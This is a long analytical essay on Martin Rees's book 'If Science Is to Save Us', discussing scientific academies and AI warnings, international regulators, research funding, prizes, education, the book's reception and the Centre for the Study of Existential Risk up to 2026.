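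The word "emergency" is difficult because it implies a judgement about how bad the danger is and how soon it will arrive, and experts disagree widely about both. The 42 signatories would be about 4 per cent of the UK-based membership that Rees mentioned, though some of the signatories are foreign members. This small share doesn't show that the other members disagree, since only mathematicians wrote the letter. Under the procedure Rees described, the Council would have to find out what the rest think, and neither the signatories nor the sceptics could dictate its decision.

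The Society took a collective position on AI after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, when it joined Britain's three other national academies in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The statement called for international collaboration to manage the risks of established and frontier AI. So the mathematicians are asking the Society to treat a risk it already acknowledges as more urgent. Under Rees's rule, it could publish an assessment of how fast AI is improving, how far experts disagree about the danger, and what the government should prepare for. It probably could not declare an emergency unless the Council found much wider agreement.

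But an academy that follows this rule and waits for experts to agree will often speak too late, because experts tend to disagree most about a danger when it is new, which is also when there is most time to prevent it. Rees praised ministers for banning beef on the bone over a chance of disaster that their adviser could not rule out. It is hard to see why an academy should need more certainty to give a warning than a government needs to impose a ban.

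### Who is free to give a warning

In the Salon article, Rees says that academics and self-employed entrepreneurs have a special obligation to speak about ethical dilemmas because they are freer than people in government or industry. Several people at AI companies tested that claim in the autumn of 2026.

The newsletter *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

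Both cases fit Rees's claim, since each man left the company he criticised. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, though they suggest that staff at some companies can say AI is dangerous and may find it harder to accuse their own employer and stay.

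Rees says less about what insiders know. The 42 mathematicians were free to speak, but they could judge the models only by what companies had released. Coxon and Robinson had seen how the companies worked, which made their criticism harder to dismiss as uninformed. An insider who resigns gradually loses that advantage, because the company changes and they no longer see what it does. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave. If they all left, the companies would have fewer people who might notice a problem and object.

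Tao's case also complicates Rees's distinction. He is an academic, but his work with AI companies made him ineligible to sign a letter he agreed with. As more academics accept money or computing power from the industry, a university post will be a weaker guarantee of independence.

### International regulators

No country can deal alone with a pathogen or an AI system that crosses borders. Rees writes in the introduction that "a key issue" is how far nations will have to yield sovereignty to new organisations similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. The Irish Times presented his view more firmly, reporting that he thinks nations must be willing to cede some sovereignty.

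Rees's two examples have very different powers. The atomic agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. A government that admits them gives up some control in return for assurance about its rivals. The World Health Organization mainly advises and coordinates, and cannot inspect a country's laboratories without permission. A new body modelled on the atomic agency would require governments to give up much more sovereignty than one modelled on the WHO.

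Inspectors can find the plants that make fuel for nuclear bombs but, as Rees reminded Tucker, biotechnology and cyber technology don't need such conspicuous facilities. AI falls in between. Companies train the largest models in enormous data centres, which are easy to find. But an inspector can't tell from outside what the computers are doing, and a copy of a finished model can run elsewhere on much less equipment. A regulator could probably monitor the training of the most powerful systems, but would struggle to control what happened to them afterwards.

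By early December 2026 governments had agreed to talk about AI, but no international body had the power to inspect it:

- **The United States and China.** Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries had announced talks and a channel for AI incidents. In November the American treasury secretary said that their leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included that agreement.
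- **The United Nations.** A conference in Geneva agreed in November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, noted that governments had not decided whether the rules would bind anyone.
- **Britain.** The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, with independent checks.

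The British proposal may come closest to what Rees had in mind, but that depends on who would do the checking and whether a government could refuse them entry.

### Research careers and the choice of problems

Chapter 4 is about getting the best from science, and Rees thinks universities are making that harder. He told Palladium that young academics face a "nastily competitive and insecure environment", with too much audit and too many short-term targets. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, scientists were about 43 on average when they won their first grant as lead investigators. Rees was luckier because he started out in the late 1960s, when universities were expanding and older academics retired on time, so young researchers could soon run their own laboratories.

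Rees wants longer-term funding and less paperwork, and wants universities to give credit for books, good blogs and public outreach as well as papers in prestigious journals. He would also like more "independent scientists", people who make money in business by their forties and then pay for their own research, as the wealthy Charles Darwin could. They might resist groupthink, but there will never be many of them, and self-funded research favours whatever interests rich people. Rees is uneasy about some private money, and complained to Palladium that ethically sensitive organisations accept donations from people who made billions from cryptocurrency.

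Rees would like Britain to have more stand-alone research institutes, especially for health and clean energy. Much of Germany's best research takes place in its Max Planck Institutes, outside the universities, where scientists can work full-time on long projects. Rees concedes that students would lose contact with leading researchers. Britain has considerable scope to move research into institutes. Adrian Smith, Nurse's predecessor at the Royal Society, told a UK parliamentary committee that 75 to 80 per cent of public research and development money goes through universities, which is unusual internationally.

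In February 2026 Nurse warned that planned cuts appeared to fall on fundamental research, and that officials might be confusing mission-driven research with curiosity-driven research. New institutes with practical targets could make that problem worse if they were paid for out of university budgets.

Rees's advice to individual scientists looks more cautious than his advice to funders, and it seems to conflict with his call for risky, long-term work. He writes in Salon that only "geniuses (or cranks)" head straight for the grandest problems. Everyone else, he says, should multiply a problem's importance by the probability of solving it and choose the problem with the highest product.

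Rees's rule, which multiplies a problem's importance by the chance of solving it, can favour ambitious research if scientists have enough time. Suppose one problem has an importance of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of success, and another has an importance of 10 and a 40 per cent chance. The products are 5 and 4, so the rule favours the riskier problem. If a grant lasts only three years, the chances of success within that period might be 1 per cent and 30 per cent. The products are then 1 and 3, so the rule favours the safer one. Short grants therefore push even a scientist who follows the rule towards modest work, and longer grants would remove some of that pressure.

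Part of the conflict remains, because a scientist who picks the long shot will still fail 19 times out of 20. A funder can accept those odds because backing 20 independent projects of this kind gives it about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. A young researcher has only one career, so funders who want risky work also have to protect people whose good ideas fail.

### The case against big prizes

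Rees called one section of chapter 4 "Why prizes can do more harm than good", and his main target is the Nobel. In *The Nobels need to overcome their three-body problem*, Rees (2017) complained that the prizes distort the public's view of which sciences matter, since they leave out mathematics and several newer fields. The prizes also hide how scientists work. Hundreds of researchers helped detect gravitational waves, the work that won the 2017 physics prize, and *The Absurdity of the Nobel Prizes in Science* quotes Rees telling BBC News that the refusal to honour groups gave a "misleading impression". He told Palladium that some winners are lucky rather than especially brilliant, and that it is a mistake to treat them as the great intellects of science.

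The Irish Times called his point fair, but noted that Rees had himself accepted the £1 million Templeton Prize in 2011. This doesn't weaken his argument, because whether prizes mislead the public or distort funding doesn't depend on who points it out. Judging the argument by the critic's own record with prizes would also leave nobody able to make it. *Prizes Like The Nobel Are Unjust*, in The Scientist, notes that critics who haven't won a big prize are accused of sour grapes, while those who have won one seem to be lording it over the rest.

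Rees may not have been inconsistent. In the 2017 article he welcomed the spread of new awards because they make the Nobels less dominant. He also chaired the committee for the Longitude Prize, and Challenge Works says the book explores how prizes can "unlock innovation". Such a prize pays for the solution to a stated problem, whereas a Nobel honours work already done.

A better objection is that new prizes may not dilute prestige. APS Physics reports that many of them go to a small group of serial winners, which would concentrate prestige further. It also cites research suggesting that prizes could affect funders' judgements about which fields are important. That supports Rees's wish that funders would ignore prizes.

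Rees's views on prizes also fit awkwardly with his advice to recruit famous allies. Dumont (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* that a group of Nobel laureates called for global safeguards on AI in July 2026. Such appeals attract attention partly because the public believes that a Nobel Prize marks out a great mind whose opinion carries weight well beyond the winner's field, a belief Rees says is untrue.

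### Schools and citizens

Rees calls formal education "one of the most sclerotic aspects of UK society". He thinks Britain and America could learn from schools in Scandinavia and the Far East. He wants broader schooling, better-paid teachers and chances to study throughout life, with more use of the internet. In an earlier lecture, The Conversation's *Astronomer Royal on science, environment and the future*, he said that science education is "not just a training for careers", because everyone will depend on technology and be vulnerable to its failures.

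His example for Palladium was a test for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test finds every case but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999, so a person who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having it. Voters who don't understand this could easily misjudge a screening programme or a system for detecting terrorists.

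Many British adults would find that calculation difficult. In the Royal Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025), a group of fellows wrote that almost half of working-age adults have numeracy no better than expected of children leaving primary school. They were disappointed by the outcome of a government curriculum review and asked for bolder reform.

Better schools would help people follow an argument about risk, but they would not make voters agree on how much to sacrifice for their grandchildren. Rees quotes H. G. Wells's line about "a race between education and catastrophe", but schooling takes a long time to have an effect, and a child who started at five in 2022 will not turn 18 until 2035. Rees told Tucker in 2019 that the misuse of biotechnology and cyber technology worried him most over the next 10 or 20 years. Most of the voters who will face those dangers have already left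 school, so adult education and honest reporting are more urgent than a new curriculum.

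## Reviews of the book, and Rees and the centre since 2022

Reviewers mostly liked *If Science Is to Save Us*, but they disagreed about whether it would appeal to voters who have already left school, an audience that a popular book can reach.

### What the reviewers said

Kerry Smith reviewed the book for *The Biologist*, the magazine of the Royal Society of Biology. Smith thought the question of how science could save people from climate catastrophe or rogue AI was only the "hook", and that Rees had really written a treatise on "how to do science well". Smith liked the anecdotes and practical suggestions and saw "endless wisdom" for people with senior jobs in science or policy, but thought the book had too much about research administration to enthral general readers.

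The reviewer for *Publishers Weekly*, the American book-trade magazine, did not share this reservation, and found Rees's reasoning "sensible and down-to-earth" and his call for change "refreshingly urgent instead of doom and gloom". The reviewer also quotes him as wanting experts "embedded in the government at a high level". In the book Rees evidently wants insiders as well as campaigners, though in interviews he can sound as if he thinks private advice to ministers is nearly useless.

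The reviewer for The Irish Times mostly summarised the book and treated it as a warning about threats to human existence. The review begins with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine and goes on to collapsing ecosystems, asteroids and poisoned oceans. Its only criticism is a remark about Rees's own Templeton Prize. Readers of the review might not have expected so much of the book to be about academies and research careers.

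Smith's description is the more accurate. The contents page of Rees's book lists 24 sections, and only the five in chapter 1 are mainly about the dangers, though a few later ones, such as those on Covid-19 and defence, come close. Rees writes in the introduction that his focus is "on scientists – their communities and their interaction with society". The title doesn't suggest much more coverage of the dangers either. The reviewer for *E&T*, an engineering magazine, called it "an unfinished thought" that could be a warning or a note of optimism, as quoted by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Rees tries to complete the thought in the last three chapters.

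Smith's doubt about general readers is more damaging, because Rees most needs to reach voters, and a book that mainly helps senior scientists will not do that. The advance endorsements give some support to Smith's view of the audience. Seven of the nine people who praise the book in its front matter had led an academy, a university, a research institute or a public body. However, the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s reviewer found the book short and easy to read.

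These endorsements are not reviews, and publishers choose them to sell books. Akademibokhandeln also prints one from Steven Pinker, who called the book "judicious and timely". Pinker is hardly a disinterested judge, since Rees thanks him in the preface for influencing parts of the book. But he disagreed with Rees about bioterrorism, one of the book's main subjects, and had a bet against him on it at the time.

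The lines from newspapers and magazines on the same page are nearly as selective. They don't show what those critics disliked, but they do show how differently people described the book. The *Financial Times* chose it as one of the best science books of 2022, while *The Times* put it among the best in philosophy and ideas. Bryan Appleyard, in *The Critic*, called it "a guide to the worst that can happen", which is close to the opposite of what *Publishers Weekly* found. Clive Cookson, in the *Financial Times*, listed "AI taking over the world" among the mega-challenges, though Rees does not.

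Smith and the reviewers for *Publishers Weekly* and *The Irish Times* did not ask whether better-run science would make people safer. In clean energy it probably would. In biology and AI, longer grants and freer researchers would speed up the discovery of dangerous techniques as well as remedies. Rees answers that citizens and governments must steer how people use discoveries, but his advice on careers and institutes does nothing by itself to steer that use.

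### The response among effective altruists

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many give existential risk a high priority. In 2022 a CSER employee used the book's publication to argue online that the movement's introductions to existential risk had neglected Rees. The employee wanted people to treat Rees as a leading advocate, like the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The employee admitted to bias, since Rees was in some sense their boss.

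The case rested on Rees's early book on the subject, his part in founding the centre, his work in the Lords and two TED talks with several million views between them. Its only assessment of the new book was the publisher's summary. Others suggested that the neglect had more to do with Oxford than with Rees, because many early researchers on existential risk had trained there and tended to cite one another.

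Two commenters were unimpressed by Rees's writing in his earlier book, *On the Future* (2018). One remembered it as thin and wrong in places, and preferred Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The preference is understandable, since Ord estimates the probability of each major risk and Rees mostly declines to. Ord is more useful for comparing dangers, but that is weak evidence about the quality of *If Science Is to Save Us*, which is mostly about how to organise science.

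### The 2023 volume and the 2026 paperback

Rees's next book on these dangers was closer to what the commenters wanted. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) collects 11 commissioned essays on how to study and manage threats to civilisation. CSER funded the volume to mark its tenth anniversary, and Rees's three fellow editors all worked on it at the centre. The University of Cambridge described the contributors as experts who worked at CSER or collaborated with it. Open Book Publishers released the book in August 2023 and made the digital version free.

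Rees (2023) took much of his *Preface* from the introduction to *If Science Is to Save Us*, often word for word, including the 45 million centuries of the Earth's history and the frog that stays in the warming tank. He changed "global pandemics", an example of a threat that could strike at any time, to "engineered pandemics", and "powerful grounds for optimism" to "some countervailing grounds". He dropped the sentence about nuclear war and the line about being evangelists for new technology. He added a question about how to balance privacy, security and freedom when even one malign person might cause global devastation.

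The question about privacy was new, and Rees came back to it in 2026. The other differences may mean little, because a preface to a book about catastrophes will naturally be gloomier than an introduction to a book about science, and the volume covers nuclear threats elsewhere.

The paperback of *If Science Is to Save Us* came out on 29 January 2026. It has 216 pages, against 200 in the hardback, but the extra pages probably reflect a new layout, because the publisher's description mentions no revision and the chapter titles are the same. The biographical note in one bookseller's listing still describes Rees as Astronomer Royal, a post he left in 2025. The text is therefore almost certainly that of 2022, with an account of AI that Rees wrote before ChatGPT was released.

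Rees took up the book's other theme, the place of scientists in society, in *The Shape of Wonder*, which he wrote with the American physicist and novelist Alan Lightman. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly called it "trenchant if overly broad" and described it as an attempt to counter growing mistrust of scientists in America. Lightman and Rees point out that scientists revise their theories when new evidence turns up, and that critics mistake this for being "wishy-washy". They also argue, according to Kirkus Reviews, that lawyers, doctors and car mechanics use the same kind of critical thinking. Trust in scientists matters to Rees's earlier argument because voters who distrust them won't press politicians to act on scientific advice.

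### New directors at the centre

CSER has had two new directors since the book appeared. CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had run a research programme on planetary threats, would become director in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, lists $1 million for the centre in a grant notice titled *University of Cambridge*. The institute says there that its support paid for a five-year director's post and that the centre could not have recruited a director without it.

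Connelly held the post for less than two years. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, joined as director in March 2025, according to her University of Cambridge staff profile, *Sonja Amadae*. Rees counts academics among the people freest to give warnings, but a centre that needs one donor's money to hire its director is less secure than that suggests, even when the donor shares its aims.

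Amadae studies nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Before she became director, she and Shahar Avin of CSER wrote about machine learning and nuclear weapons. In May 2026, when Cambridge helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons, she warned that a new nuclear arms race might be under way (University of Cambridge, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, 2026).

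She also argues for studying risks together. Feder (2026), in the *Physics Today* article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports her example that a volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so measures that keep people fed would help with all of them. This is useful to anyone who distrusts estimates of rare events, because a government can justify food reserves without knowing which disaster is most likely. The approach works less well for an engineered pathogen, where preventing the release is much better than coping with it, and prevention depends on details of the particular technology.

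Some of the centre's current work goes straight to people with power:

- Researchers have worked inside government agencies to pass on findings about arms control and online regulation.
- One researcher developed a bond index to help big investors see where their money goes, so that they can avoid fossil fuels or AI if they wish.
- Staff have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders to show how easily their decisions can make conflict more likely.

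Amadae told Feder it was "eye-opening" how easily the military leaders could be talked into buying more types of weapons. That is one participant's impression, but it is a good example of what campaigners could not have learned from outside. The whole list fits the case for direct advice better than it fits Rees's preference for working through voters.

In 2025 CSER also began a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class, about 30 students from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026, and they are going into jobs in areas including finance, the civil service and think tanks. The centre plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027. Rees complains in the 2023 preface that universities give these subjects too little priority. The degree should outlast any one director or grant, provided students keep applying.

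### What Rees said in 2026

Rees gave a talk at Downing College, Cambridge, on 18 March 2026. Judging by the Better Futures Programme's account, *Existential Risks (and Hopes)* (2026), much of it could have come from the book. He again told scientists to find more Attenboroughs and Thunbergs, because "we only have one vote ourselves".

However, his priorities had changed since the book, in which he thought climate change might prove worse than pandemics. At Downing he called engineered pandemics his "number one fear" and was cautiously optimistic about climate. He saw a credible path to low-carbon energy through solar power, storage and grids that cross continents. He thought success depended on clean technology becoming cheap fast enough for poorer countries to skip fossil fuels, as many skipped landlines. If they burn more fossil fuels instead, he said, fully decarbonising Europe will make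 very little difference.

These positions are consistent, since an engineered pathogen could be far worse than Covid-19 and could arrive much sooner than the worst of the warming. Rees also listed nuclear conflict among the nine nuclear-armed states as one of the main dangers, alongside pandemics and AI, which gives it more prominence than it has in the mega-challenges.

Rees's views on AI had hardly changed. He argued that a society so dependent on global systems that their breakdown would ruin it may be a more immediate danger than a rogue superintelligence. When Feder asked about his worst nightmare, he named an engineered pandemic or the collapse of electricity and internet networks. He objected to algorithms that make decisions nobody can inspect or contest, and he still wanted governments to tax the wealth from AI and spend the revenue on carers.

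Others in the field are closer to Rees than the argument about superintelligence might suggest. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told Feder that the worry is generally "AI plus something else", such as infrastructure or the command of nuclear weapons. Jo Jiao, a student who helped to start an AI safety group there, ranks misuse above a system "conspiring against humans" but counts both as main risks. Rees can emphasise breakdown without dismissing the risk of a hostile system. The more a society relies on AI to run its networks, the more damage it would suffer if a system failed, or if it worked well but pursued the wrong goal.

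The bigger change is in how Rees talks about technology. Around the time of publication, he repeated to the IET, Britain's engineering institution, the book's line about evangelists for new technology. At Downing he said, "Whatever can be done will be done by someone somewhere. And that's a nightmare." He has held both views for decades, but the second makes the first hard to apply to biology. If somebody will eventually misuse any technique that spreads widely enough, governments have to restrict some techniques or watch the people who can use them.

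Rees told Feder that he worries about how to remove the risk from a lone person in a laboratory "without intrusive surveillance". Screening people has the same problem as his rare-disease test. If a million people had the necessary skills and ten of them were dangerous, a system that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would put about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion for every dangerous one. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be less intrusive, because they apply to materials rather than to people's private lives, but they would miss anyone who could make the DNA themselves.
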